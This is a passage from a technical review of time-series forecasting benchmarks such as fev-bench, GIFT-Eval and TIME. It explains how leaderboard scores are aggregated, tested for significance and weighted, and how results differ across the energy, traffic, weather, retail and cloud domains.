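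Pretrained models can have the same bias, but it is harder to see. If developers pretrain several versions and release the one that scores highest on a public benchmark, its score on that benchmark will be too favourable, even if the released model is deterministic.

### What a results table should disclose

Different models need different information beside their scores.

| Model | Information to publish |
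|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Exact checkpoint, how the developers chose it, and either "deterministic" or the number of samples and sampling seeds |
| Fine-tuned | Starting checkpoint, number of fine-tuning runs, mean and standard deviation for each dataset, and any failed runs |
| Neural network trained on the dataset | Number of training runs and tuning searches, mean and standard deviation for each dataset, and any failed runs |
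| ARIMA or exponential smoothing | Software version, settings and length of history used |

For runs that involve chance, the table should also state what the seed changes. Repeating both the tuning search and the training, as Windmann and colleagues did, measures more of the variation than retraining with fixed settings.

Evaluators should also report the number of forecast dates and series behind every entry, and publish the errors for each window. Readers can then calculate the uncertainty of the gap between two models directly. This gap varies less than either model's score because both models usually have larger errors in the same weeks.

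For a deterministic model, "deterministic" is a better entry than "± 0.000". Readers who see a zero next to a fine-tuned model's "± 0.066" could think the zero-shot score predicts future accuracy more reliably, when both scores may come from the same five test windows.

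## How scores become a ranking

Running every model on every task produces a table of errors, with one row per task and one column per model. Each cell is usually an average over the task's series and test windows. To turn the table into a leaderboard, the evaluator fills any empty cells, combines each column into a single number and sorts the models by that number. Different ways of combining the errors in a column can put different models first.

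### Why a plain average fails

A single series can ruin an arithmetic mean of scores, the obvious way to combine them. The electricity data that Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi collected for their January 2026 hold-out originally had 47 series. One was the hydroelectric output of a Danish price area with practically no hydro power, and every reading was zero except one of 0.000001. MASE divides the forecast error by the average seasonal naive error on the history, which was about $10^{-9}$ for this series. The two neural networks forecast small positive values instead of exactly zero, so their MASE scores were 400 million and 60 million.

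Averaged over 47 series, those two scores raise the networks' mean MASE to about 8.5 million and 1.3 million, compared with 1.4 and 1.2 when the hydro series is left out. Ranks are much harder to distort, because with 13 methods one series can move an average rank by at most 12/47, or about a quarter of a place. The rank-based conclusion for electricity was the same with and without the hydro series. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then excluded that series under a general rule that drops any series with fewer than three distinct values in its history.

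Even without such accidents, an arithmetic mean gives more weight to tasks with large errors. In the same study, Chronos-2 had a mean MASE of 2.390 on exchange rates and 0.620 on monthly pageviews. A 10% improvement on exchange rates would therefore lower its overall mean almost four times as much as a 10% improvement on pageviews.

Dividing each error by a baseline's error on the same task puts all tasks on one scale, but the arithmetic mean of these ratios is misleading because it depends on which model is the baseline. Suppose a model's error is half the baseline's on one task and twice the baseline's on another. The ratios average 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than the baseline. If the two swap roles, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the old baseline looks 25% worse than the model. The geometric mean, which multiplies $n$ ratios and takes the $n$th root, is 1 in both cases.

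Geometric and arithmetic means can give opposite results in practice. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) tests ways of improving forecasts by using more computation at prediction time. On fev-bench, one family of these methods improved the skill score, which uses a geometric mean, but worsened the arithmetic mean of the raw errors.

### Win rate, average rank and skill score

fev-bench ranks models by two numbers. For $R$ tasks and $M$ models, let $E_{rj}$ be the error of model $j$ on task $r$. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models that model $j$ wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

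$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k\neq j}\Big(\mathbf 1[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\Big).$$

Many other leaderboards use the average rank, which produces the same order. On a single task, the model in first place beats all $M-1$ rivals, and each place further down costs one win. A model in place $\rho$ therefore beats $M-\rho$ rivals. Averaged over all tasks, this gives

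$$W_j=\frac{M-\bar\rho_j}{M-1},$$

where $\bar\rho_j$ is the model's average rank. The formula also holds with ties if tied models share the average of their places. Chronos-2's win rate of 91.4% among 21 models is the same result as an average rank of 2.7.

Average ranks are hard to compare between leaderboards because they grow with the number of entries. In *Toto 2.0*, the largest version of the model leads the pretrained models on both benchmarks, with an average rank of 20.3 on GIFT-Eval and 3.43 on TIME. Much of that difference is probably because GIFT-Eval has more entries.

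Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo scores also rank models in the same order as win rates if every model has run on every task. TS-Arena, the live energy benchmark, does not meet that condition because its models joined on different dates.

The skill score takes the size of each lead into account. With the seasonal naive forecast as the baseline $\beta$, it is

$$S_j=1-\left(\prod_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}};\,0.01,\,100\right)\right)^{1/R}.$$

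The clip function replaces ratios below 0.01 with 0.01 and ratios above 100 with 100. Without the lower limit, a model with zero error on one task would have a skill score of 100%, however badly it did on the others. The upper limit restricts how much one very bad result can hurt a model's score. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, one ratio of 100 multiplies the overall error ratio by $100^{1/100}$, or about 1.05. BOOM, Datadog's benchmark of computer-monitoring data, handles zeros with a geometric mean shifted by a small constant.

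If no ratio reaches a limit, the choice of baseline has no effect on the order of the models. The average reduction in error from model $k$ to model $j$ is then

$$S_{jk}=1-\frac{1-S_j}{1-S_k}.$$

On fev-bench, Chronos-2 has a skill score of 47.3% and TiRex has 42.6%, a gap of 4.7 points. Their relative errors are 0.527 and 0.574, so Chronos-2's error is about 8% lower than TiRex's ($1-0.527/0.574$).

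The geometric mean limits the effect of extreme scores on the average across tasks, but fev-bench still uses an arithmetic mean across the series within each task. A series like the Danish one could therefore inflate the error for its whole task before the geometric mean is calculated, so Shchur and colleagues' check for near-zero denominators is necessary.

### When win rate and skill disagree

The table shows four imaginary models on three tasks where the baseline's error is always 1. The win rates leave out the baseline.

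| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Skill score | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.9% | 67% | 67% |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 18.5% | 33% | 78% |
| C | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 13.0% | – | 44% |
| D | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 8.4% | – | 11% |

When only A and B are compared, A wins two of the three tasks, so it has the higher win rate. But its two leads are small, and its loss on the third task is large. The product of A's errors is 0.972, whose cube root is 0.991, so its skill score is 0.9%. For B, the product is 0.5415 and the cube root is 0.815, which gives a skill score of 18.5%.

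When C and D are added to the leaderboard, B beats both of them on all three tasks, while A beats them on the first two and loses to both on the third. A now wins 6 of its 9 comparisons and B wins 7, so B moves into first place on win rate, even though A still beats B on two of the three tasks. The forecasts and skill scores of A and B have not changed.

A family of models could have this effect on a real leaderboard. Toto 2.0 comes in five sizes, all trained with the same recipe, so they probably do well on similar tasks. A rival that is weak on those tasks may lose to all five. A single model has less influence. When Shchur and colleagues removed Moirai-2.0 from fev-bench, Chronos-Bolt's win rate rose from 67.0% to 68.1%, and the skill scores did not change.

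Comparing two models directly avoids the problem, because other entries don't affect the result. In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) compare their successor to TiRex with Chronos-2 in this way. On fev-bench, TiRex-2 beats Chronos-2 on 51% of the tasks but has a skill score 1.8 points lower, so its losses must be larger on average than its wins.

Someone who wants the model more likely to have the lower error on one new dataset should look at the direct win rate. The skill score is more relevant to a company that forecasts many series and whose costs grow in proportion to the error. That company should also check the individual tasks, since a large lead on a few of them can produce a high skill score. In the example, B's whole advantage over A comes from the third task.

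### Failed runs

When a model fails on a fev-bench task, the benchmark substitutes the seasonal naive forecast's error, so the task counts as a ratio of 1 in the skill score. This slightly lowers the score of a model that otherwise beats seasonal naive. The statistical ensemble, which combines several classical methods, ran out of time on four tasks and has a skill score of 20.7%. Its score on the 96 tasks it completed is 21.5%.

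If a model would do worse than the seasonal naive forecast on a task, it scores better by crashing. AutoETS, an automated version of exponential smoothing, has a skill score of −26.8% under quantile loss, but its win rate of 33.0% is well above the seasonal naive forecast's 19.6%, and its skill score under MASE is slightly positive, at 2.3%. A few extremely inaccurate forecast ranges probably explain the low score under quantile loss. If six tasks reached the upper limit of 100 and AutoETS did as well on the rest as AutoTheta, a similar classical method, its score would be about −25%, close to the actual figure. In that case, crashing on those six tasks would have given it a positive score.

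Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi saw this kind of failure on two of their three pageview groups, where AutoETS had quantile losses of around $10^{14}$, while its single-value forecasts were poor but finite. They marked the results as divergent instead of printing the numbers. A benchmark can treat crashes and terrible forecasts more evenly by giving a failed run the worse of the seasonal naive score and a fixed penalty, and by publishing the number of failures beside the score, as fev-bench does.

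Leaving the cells empty instead reduces the number of tasks on which all the models can be compared. The methods in *A Verifier from the Past* that improved skill have no results for eight short-horizon tasks, so a fair comparison has to exclude those tasks for every model.

### What the significance tests measure

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its designers could have chosen. Shchur and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to estimate how much a comparison depends on that choice. They draw 100 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 100 in fev-bench, so some tasks appear several times and about 37 are left out. They recalculate the win rate and skill score between two models on the drawn tasks. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The bootstrap is "paired" because each draw keeps both models' errors on a task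 together, so a task that is hard for both does not add noise to the comparison.

For TiRex-2 against Chronos-2, the interval for the win rate runs from 41% to 60%. That is about the width expected from 100 independent tasks, where a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. A model generally needs to win about 60 tasks out of 100 before the interval excludes a tie.

Variation between training runs or test windows adds to the differences between tasks, so the bootstrap includes some of it, but it misses anything that affects all the tasks together, such as an unusually good pretraining run. Podest and colleagues measured the variation between pretraining runs by training TiRex-2 with up to six seeds. Its skill score on fev-bench had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, so Chronos-2's lead of 1.8 points is very unlikely to come from TiRex-2's seed, though a lead of 0.2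 points could.

Other studies test ranks. The Friedman test starts by ranking the $M$ models on each of $R$ tasks or series. If all the models were equally good, their average ranks would all be close to $(M+1)/2$. The test measures how far they are from that value:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12R}{M(M+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\bar\rho_j-\frac{M+1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

A large value suggests that at least one model differs from the others, without identifying which. The Nemenyi test then compares pairs of models. It counts two models as different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

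$$\mathrm{CD}=q\,\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{6R}} .$$

The factor $q$ grows with the number of models because there are more pairs to compare. For 13 models at the 5% level, $q$ is 3.31. Two models must then be at least 0.82 places apart with 500 series, or 2.69 with 46 series.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi appear to have used a smaller threshold. They count six models as statistically tied with Theta on the 46 electricity series, but a critical difference of 2.69 gives ten, including LightGBM and N-BEATS. On daily pageviews, three models would be tied with TimesFM-3 instead of two. The corrected threshold strengthens their main argument because it leaves even fewer clear differences between the leading models.

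The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two models and partly accounts for the size of the differences between their scores. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks separately for each model's wins. In the example above, A beats B by 0.05 on two tasks and loses by 0.60 on the third. The two small differences share ranks 1 and 2, so each gets 1.5, and the large one gets rank 3. Both models total 3, so they tie. Three tasks are far too few for a significant result in any case.

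Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compare the best of the 13 methods in each group with the other 12. Testing many pairs increases the chance of a false positive, so they apply the Holm correction. To be significant, the smallest of the 12 p-values must be below 0.05/12 (about 0.004), the next smallest below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The correction does not account for their using the same data to choose the best method.

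| Method | What varies by chance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paired bootstrap | Which tasks are in the benchmark | Effects shared by all tasks, such as the pretraining seed |
| Friedman | The order of the models on each task or series | The size of each lead, and which models differ |
| Nemenyi | The order of the models on each task or series | The size of each lead |
| Wilcoxon with Holm correction | Which of two models wins each difference | How much larger the biggest differences are than the rest |

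Shchur and colleagues prefer confidence intervals to the Nemenyi test because an interval shows how large the difference might be, while the test gives only a yes or no and often misses real differences. This is a good reason to publish intervals, but neither method helps if the rows of the table are not independent.

### Correlated tasks

All four methods, as these studies use them, treat each row as separate evidence. GIFT-Eval has 97 configurations from 23 datasets, or about 4.2 per dataset. A model that forecasts one dataset well at a short horizon will often do well at the medium and long horizons too, so those three wins are weaker evidence than wins on three unrelated datasets.

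A standard approximation for the number of independent tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number per dataset and $\rho$ is now the correlation between results from the same dataset. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 97 configurations would be worth about 37 independent tasks. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% would grow from 10 to 16 percentage points. A model that won 62% of the configurations would seem clearly better if the evaluator ignored the correlation, but not after allowing for it.

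fev-bench avoids repeated horizons but still has related tasks. It includes the ETT data and Texas electricity data at four sampling frequencies each, six tasks from British COVID-19 statistics, and 15 from Datadog's monitoring data. The bootstrap draws these as if they were unrelated, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

One remedy is to resample whole datasets in the bootstrap, keeping each dataset's tasks together. Another is to average within each dataset first. IND-Eval, a benchmark of 187 industrial forecasting tasks, takes the geometric mean of the results within each dataset and then across datasets, so a dataset with ten tasks counts no more than a dataset with one.

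Weighting can change the order in the middle of a table. Shchur and colleagues recalculated fev-bench's win rates, giving each group of sampling frequencies the same total weight. The first four places stayed the same, but the statistical ensemble rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, while TFT, the best neural network trained on each dataset, fell from 51.4% to 45.5%.

Correlation also affects tests across series. The 300 weather series in the January hold-out all cover the same two days, and nearby cities share the same weather. A very small p-value from this hold-out is good evidence about those two days but much weaker evidence about the rest of the year.

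### The fev-bench results

These are Shchur and colleagues' main results for all 100 tasks, under both error measures. Where a model's pretraining data overlapped with a task, they replaced its score on that task with Chronos-Bolt's.

| Model | Win rate, quantile loss | Skill, quantile loss | Win rate, MASE | Skill, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% | 87.2% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% | 77.0% | 30.0% |
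| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% | 76.1% | 30.2% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 32.2% | 45.7% | 20.5% |
| Sundial | 48.0% | 33.4% | 53.6% | 24.7% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 20.7% | 47.7% | 16.4% |
| CatBoost | 34.4% | 23.0% | 52.4% | 23.7% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

Chronos-2 has a statistically clear lead over every other model under quantile loss. The bootstrap shows no clear difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, and under MASE, TiRex has the higher win rate while TimesFM-2.5 has the higher skill score. Whichever of the two a leaderboard lists second, the data do not show that it is better than the other.

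The gap between the best pretrained model and the best dataset-trained one is much larger. Chronos-2's quantile loss is about 22% lower than TFT's. But Sundial, also pretrained, has a lower win rate than TFT under quantile loss, and its skill score is only 1.2 points higher. Shchur and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe all the pretrained models as substantially more accurate than the best dataset-trained models.

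CatBoost, which combines many decision trees and trains on each dataset, ranks 15th of the 21 models by win rate under quantile loss. Under MASE it ranks 10th and overtakes TFT, which drops from 9th to 13th. CatBoost's skill score barely changes, while TFT's falls by almost 12 points. CatBoost therefore seems to produce good single-value forecasts but poor ranges. Its MASE rank is more useful to a company that needs only one number per day, and its quantile rank to one that sets safety margins from the ranges.

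### Standings in October 2026

Several newer models have overtaken Chronos-2. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) compares its models with the leading entries on GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench as of 15 October 2026. GIFT-Eval and TIME publish the error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so the table shows 1 minus that error, which gives skill scores for all three benchmarks. The scores use CRPS on GIFT-Eval and TIME, and scaled quantile loss on fev-bench.

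| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 55.4% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma | 54.8% | 46.6% | 49.4% |
| TimesFM-3 | 54.4% | 46.4% | 49.0% |
| Toto 2.0, 2.5 billion parameters | 52.4% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 | 52.2% | – | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 | 51.5% | 44.4% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 42.2% |

The top three models (the second is from The Forecasting Company) rank in the same order on every benchmark, but the order below them varies. Toto 2.0 is ahead of Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval and TIME but almost three points behind on fev-bench, where nearly half the tasks have covariates that Chronos-2 can use.

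The top-ranked model on GIFT-Eval has changed as quickly as on TIME. *Toto 2.0* reported the best average rank among pretrained models in May, and Jain and Sen reported it for TimesFM-3 in August. By October, Timestral led, again according to its developers.

Timestral's error is 1% to 2% lower than t0-gamma's on the three benchmarks. Petralia and colleagues report that Timestral wins a majority of tasks against every competitor they selected, but with about 100 tasks, a majority below 60% could easily be chance. The consistent lead across benchmarks is better evidence, although the benchmarks share some data. On IND-Eval, the lead over t0-gamma is larger, about 7%. Overlap between Timestral's undisclosed training data and the test data could account for some of these differences.

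One name can also stand for more than one model. Podest and colleagues pretrained a separate TiRex-2 checkpoint for each benchmark, leaving out the datasets that overlapped with it. GIFT-Eval lists a second TiRex-2 entry in its "pretrained" category. That entry scores 53.3%, and the zero-shot entry scores 52.2%. *t0* (2026) likewise describes different checkpoints for GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. A user who downloads one of these checkpoints cannot assume that the scores from both benchmarks apply to it.

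Ranked models usually differ in training data as well as architecture, so a higher position does not show that a model has a better architecture. In *Beyond the leaderboard*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer, PatchTST-FM, on public data with a long context and a careful masking procedure. On GIFT-Eval, it narrowly beat TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and FlowState, which all have more specialised designs.

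An overall score can also hide differences between types of series. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) compares models on eight structural features of time series. On GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks, TimesFM-3 has the lowest error for six features and Toto 2.0 for the other two. The gap between the two models is under 3% for most features, but for one, TimesFM-3's relative error is 0.598 and Toto 2.0's is 0.633. A user whose data have that feature would gain more from choosing TimesFM-3 than the overall ranking suggests.

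## What the rankings say about energy, traffic, weather and retail

In October 2026, Timestral led GIFT-Eval, TIME and fev-bench. A grid operator might draw three conclusions from this, each of which needs different evidence: that Timestral is the right model for the operator's own load, that it is the best model for energy data, and that pretrained models now beat dataset-trained ones in general.

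### What each claim would need

An evaluator needs data from only one task to claim that a model suits that task. A utility can compare two models on its own hourly load without using public datasets. But it needs forecasts from many dates, spread over working days, holidays and seasons, because the test dates represent the future dates on which it will use the model.

To claim that a model is better on average for utilities, an evaluator needs a random sample of utilities from a defined group, such as all European network companies with two years of hourly records. The average error in the sample then estimates the average error in the group. Adding companies to the sample makes this estimate more precise, while adding meters from the same company helps much less.

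The claim that pretrained models are better in general also needs a sample of models. Pretrained models include both Chronos-2 and Sundial, which score far apart on fev-bench, and dataset-trained models range from a carefully tuned regression to a network on default settings. A comparison between only the best model of each kind applies only to those two models. The claim also covers all forecasting problems, and nobody has a list of those to sample from.

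The benchmarks here use datasets their designers could obtain, not a random sample. In fev-bench, 17 of the 20 retail tasks come from forecasting competitions. Companies that supply competition data usually have orderly records and many products, unlike a corner shop with gaps in its sales history. Many benchmarks also reuse older data. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built TIME, show that later benchmarks drew mainly on the long-horizon set and the Monash archive.

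Curators then remove series that look unsuitable, as TIME did. Before running any model on Huawei's cloud data, Toner and colleagues dropped series that had little activity or were highly random, so their results do not describe Huawei's cloud as a whole. Adding more datasets doesn't fix this selection bias. A hundred public datasets can give a precise average for the kind of data that people publish, but that average may still be wrong for data they don't publish.

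### Inside the domain labels

Shchur and colleagues count the datasets in three benchmarks by domain. The last column counts each provider, competition or collection in fev-bench once, even if it appears at several sampling frequencies.

| Domain | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench | Separate sources in fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16 | 4 | 26 | 10 |
| Retail | 4 | 6 | 20 | 8 |
| Cloud computing | 8 | 3 | 20 | 3 |
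| Traffic and transport | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Weather and nature | 9 | 16 | 5 | 2 |

The energy label covers very different quantities. The energy datasets in fev-bench include electricity prices in five markets, regional load, solar and wind output, and the oil temperature of electrical transformers. Prices can jump within an hour, while a whole country's load changes smoothly, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Four of the 26 datasets are versions of ETT, recorded from the same two transformers whose data dominate the long-horizon set.

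All seven traffic datasets in fev-bench come from GIFT-Eval, so a good traffic result on one benchmark adds little evidence beyond a good result on the other. The datasets cover road sensors in Seattle, taxis in Shenzhen and a collection called M-DENSE.

In the older Traffic dataset, the same rush hours and public holidays affect most of the 862 Bay Area sensors. If the correlation between sensors' results were only 0.1, the approximation for correlated tasks would give

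$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{862}{1+861\times 0.1}\approx 10 .$$

The 862 sensors would then count as about ten independent ones, all in one region. The name "Traffic" also doesn't always refer to the same dataset, since another study uses it for one with 207 daily series.

The 21 variables in the Weather dataset are not independent tests either, because temperature, humidity and air pressure at one station depend on each other. Under the usual split, a network trains on data up to about 12 September 2020 and is tested on data from about 19 October to the end of December. A score on Weather therefore measures forecast accuracy over ten weeks of one autumn and early winter in one German city. The same station supplies three of the five nature datasets in fev-bench, and the other two contain air quality measurements from an Italian city.

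Qiao and colleagues argue that domain labels are too coarse to guide the choice of a model, since series from different fields can behave alike. In TIME's comparison by type of series, Toto ranks third on series whose statistical properties change over time and sixth on series where they stay the same. The models' errors also differ more on strongly seasonal series than on weakly seasonal ones, where most models have about 0.7 times the error of the seasonal naive forecast. For most features, a series counts as "strong" if it is above TIME's median for that feature, so it might fall into the other group in a different collection.

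### What retail and weather tests leave out

Suppose a supermarket sells 100 pots of yoghurt on a normal day and 250 on a discount day, and it discounts yoghurt one day in ten. A model that isn't given the discount dates minimises its absolute error by forecasting 100 every day, so its forecast is 150 pots too low on every discount day. The supermarket most needs a forecast on those days, and it knows the dates in advance.

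GIFT-Eval's four sales datasets have no prices or promotions, so its retail results compare only how well models forecast from past sales. Chronos-2 and the tree-based models that many retailers train themselves can use such data, but that advantage doesn't show up in these results.

In fev-bench, 15 of the 20 retail tasks have covariates known in advance, and these 15 make up half of the benchmark's tasks with such covariates. The daily M5 task has eight of them, and the task from the online grocer Rohlik has 13. Covariates reduced error substantially for both models that Shchur and colleagues tested with and without them. *t0* reports that adding covariates raised its model's skill score by 6.3 points on tasks where they were known in advance, but by only 2.7 points where they were known only up to the present.

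A retailer may also want to know how much it would sell at a price it has never charged. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tests this by setting covariates to future values that the model has not seen. This is harder than forecasting sales at the planned price. If a shop has always cut prices just before a holiday, its records don't show how much of the increase in sales came from the price and how much from the holiday.

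The retail tests cover many products but few dates. Seven of fev-bench's 20 retail tasks have a single test window, including all three from M5. The daily M5 task covers 30,490 product series, or about 850,000 sales figures, all from the same 28 days.

Weather tests differ even more from the work of a weather service. A service's forecast for Jena starts from measurements across the whole atmosphere and calculates how the air will move. A model tested on the Weather dataset receives only past readings from the station, so it has no information about a storm still 500 kilometres away. The rankings here show which model best extends a station's record. None of them includes a weather service's forecast, so the top-ranked model could still be much less accurate than such a forecast.

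### Results by domain

Salesforce AI Research broke down its 2024 GIFT-Eval results by domain. The scores below are CRPS relative to the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. The number of configurations was derived from the published average ranks.

| Domain | Configurations | Best pretrained model | Best dataset-trained model | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 32 | 0.626, Moirai (large) | 0.652, PatchTST | Moirai (large) |
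| Transport | 15 | 0.478, Moirai (base) | 0.485, TFT | TFT |
| Nature | 15 | 0.378, Moirai (large) | 0.392, iTransformer | Moirai (large) |
| Sales | 4 | 0.365, TimesFM | 0.364, TFT | TimesFM |
| Web and cloud | 20 | 0.724, VisionTS | 0.518, PatchTST | PatchTST |

Only the cloud result is clear-cut, with the best pretrained model's error 40% higher than PatchTST's. The other gaps are 4% or less. On transport, average error and average rank give different winners. On sales, four configurations are too few to distinguish 0.364 from 0.365. The best model in each column also changes from row to row, but a user would have to choose one before seeing the test scores.

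Pretrained models' weaker results on transport and cloud data may be due more to forecast horizon than to how predictable the data is. Pretrained models led at short horizons and PatchTST led at medium and long ones, and the mix of horizons differs by domain. The four sales datasets, for example, appear only at the short horizon. In a blog post about the results, Salesforce suggests that pretrained models struggle with transport and cloud data because they are less predictable, with weak trends or variance that changes over time. But its paper also lists nature and sales as having highly changeable variance, and pretrained models did well on both.

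These results are also two years old. Zero-shot models lead the newer GIFT-Eval snapshot in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, but its overall average does not show whether they have caught up on cloud data.

**Energy.** Two small studies seem to contradict each other. The first, *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026), tested six pretrained models on one series each from energy, traffic and finance. The energy series contains 17 months of hourly electricity data from Poland's national grid in 2024 and 2025. For 12-hour forecasts, Chronos-2, TiRex and Sundial had errors of about 3.9%, compared with 14% for ARIMA and 13% for a running average. Four weeks ahead, Chronos-2 had an error of 6.4% and ARIMA 19%.

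The baselines were weak, however. The study had no seasonal naive forecast, and its description of ARIMA mentions no seasonal component, so much of the gap may reflect the daily cycle. It also included a deliberately small PatchTST, trained only on the context and one horizon before each test window. For the 12-hour forecasts, that was 252 of more than 12,000 available hours. The result is good evidence that zero-shot models can forecast Polish electricity data accurately, but it doesn't show that they would beat a properly trained competitor.

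Karaouli and colleagues compared models on the daily electricity consumption of one home in 2023 and 2024. SAMFormer, a network with fewer than 50,000 parameters, had a mean absolute error of 4.28 over five seeds when trained from scratch, while a fine-tuned TimesFM with 500 million parameters had 4.49. Both read 128 days and forecast the next 128. SAMFormer's attention works across variables, and this dataset has only one, so the network is probably close to a linear regression here.

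In the same paper, however, zero-shot TiRex had an error of 3.78 with the same context and horizon, lower than SAMFormer's. If the two tables use the same test days, the best model in the study was a pretrained one with no fine-tuning. The test period must be short, because each forecast needs 256 days and the whole record has only 731.

The two studies also cover very different series. The load on a national grid is the total consumption of millions of customers, so individual habits largely cancel out and the daily and weekly cycles remain. A single home's consumption depends on holidays, guests and broken appliances. Results can differ even between grids. In the January 2026 hold-out, for example, the classical Theta method ranked first on Danish electricity.

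**Traffic.** Michael and colleagues used vehicle counts from one junction in Iași, Romania, recorded every second for about two hours. The best pretrained models had an error of 17% when forecasting ten seconds ahead, compared with 22% for ARIMA. Chronos-2 had an error of 28% at thirty minutes ahead, compared with 35% for the running average, but the recording is long enough for only two such forecasts. These results are weak evidence of how well the models would forecast the next day's rush hour. TimesFM led the zero-shot results on the Bay Area Traffic data in TSFM-Bench, but it had already trained on that dataset.

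**Weather.** Pretrained models have small leads on GIFT-Eval's nature data and on the weather series in the January hold-out, while PatchTST is slightly ahead on the Jena data in TSFM-Bench. These differences are so small that a different station, season or baseline could change the winner.

**Retail.** GIFT-Eval's domain table shows a tie on retail data that has no prices or promotions. fev-bench has much better retail data, but Shchur and colleagues report the models' accuracy for all domains combined, so a retailer can't tell from the overall ranking whether Chronos-2's lead is as large on retail tasks as elsewhere.

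**Cloud computing.** The clearest evidence against zero-shot models comes from Toner and colleagues, who tested six of them on 50 series of requests to Huawei's cloud service, grouped into four datasets, at three horizons. The seasonal naive forecast had a lower MASE than all six models in all 12 combinations of dataset and horizon. On the second dataset at the longest horizon, its MASE was 1.818, compared with 6.346 for TimesFM.

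The test put pretrained models at a disadvantage because their context was at most 520 five-minute steps, or about 43 hours, which is less than two full daily cycles. The seasonal naive forecast needs only one day of data, and the evaluators gave it the cycle length. The study also used the smallest version of Chronos and the small version of Moirai. Modern models with contexts of 8,000 steps or more could use four weeks of the same data, so the result may not apply to them.

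Toner and colleagues also overstate the case for their linear model. They write that no pretrained model did as well as either baseline, but VisionTS beat the linear model in five of the 12 combinations. It did so mostly because its forecasts resembled the seasonal naive forecast. The median correlation between the two sets of forecasts was 0.9992 on the first dataset.

### How much the choice of datasets matters

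*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a researcher could mislead readers by choosing which datasets to report. It ranked 13 models on every possible subset of a given size from 13 datasets. With four datasets, a common number in papers, six of the models came first on at least one subset, and ten reached the top three on at least one. With three datasets, 12 could reach the top three.

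Going from three datasets to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong model as best by about 40%, but ten of the 13 models could still reach the top three. The study includes seven classical methods and six neural networks but no pretrained models. It measures how much a determined researcher could influence the rankings by choosing datasets, not what usually happens. Even with a free choice of four datasets, seven models could never come first.

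fev-bench provides evidence on the other side. Shchur and colleagues recalculated its scores so that each of the seven domains had the same total weight. In symbols, the average log error relative to the seasonal naive forecast is

$$\bar L=\sum_{g} w_g\,\bar L_g ,$$

where $\bar L_g$ is the average in domain $g$, $w_g$ is the domain's weight, and the skill score is $1-e^{\bar L}$. In the normal ranking, energy has a weight of 0.26 and nature 0.05. With equal weights, both have 1/7, or about 0.14.

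| Model | Win rate, equal tasks | Win rate, equal domains | Skill, equal tasks | Skill, equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 47.3% | 45.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 84.1% | 42.6% | 41.7% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 67.5% | 67.3% | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 67.0% | 67.5% | 38.9% | 38.1% |
| TFT | 51.4% | 48.7% | 32.2% | 28.8% |
| Statistical ensemble | 45.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
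| CatBoost | 34.4% | 33.0% | 23.0% | 20.6% |

When each domain counts equally, only Moirai-2.0 and Chronos-Bolt swap places in the win-rate ranking of the 12 listed models. Two pairs swap in the skill-score ranking. Chronos-2's lead over TFT rises from 22% to 23%, so the large number of energy, retail and cloud tasks does not explain its lead.

The two findings are compatible because selecting a few datasets can change a ranking much more than reweighting all of them. Suppose model A beats model B on 60 of 100 tasks. A supporter of B can pick four of the other 40 tasks and report four wins out of four. Even if the four tasks are drawn at random, B wins at least three of them about 18% of the time. Reweighting keeps all 100 tasks, so A usually stays ahead unless its wins are concentrated in the domains that lose weight.

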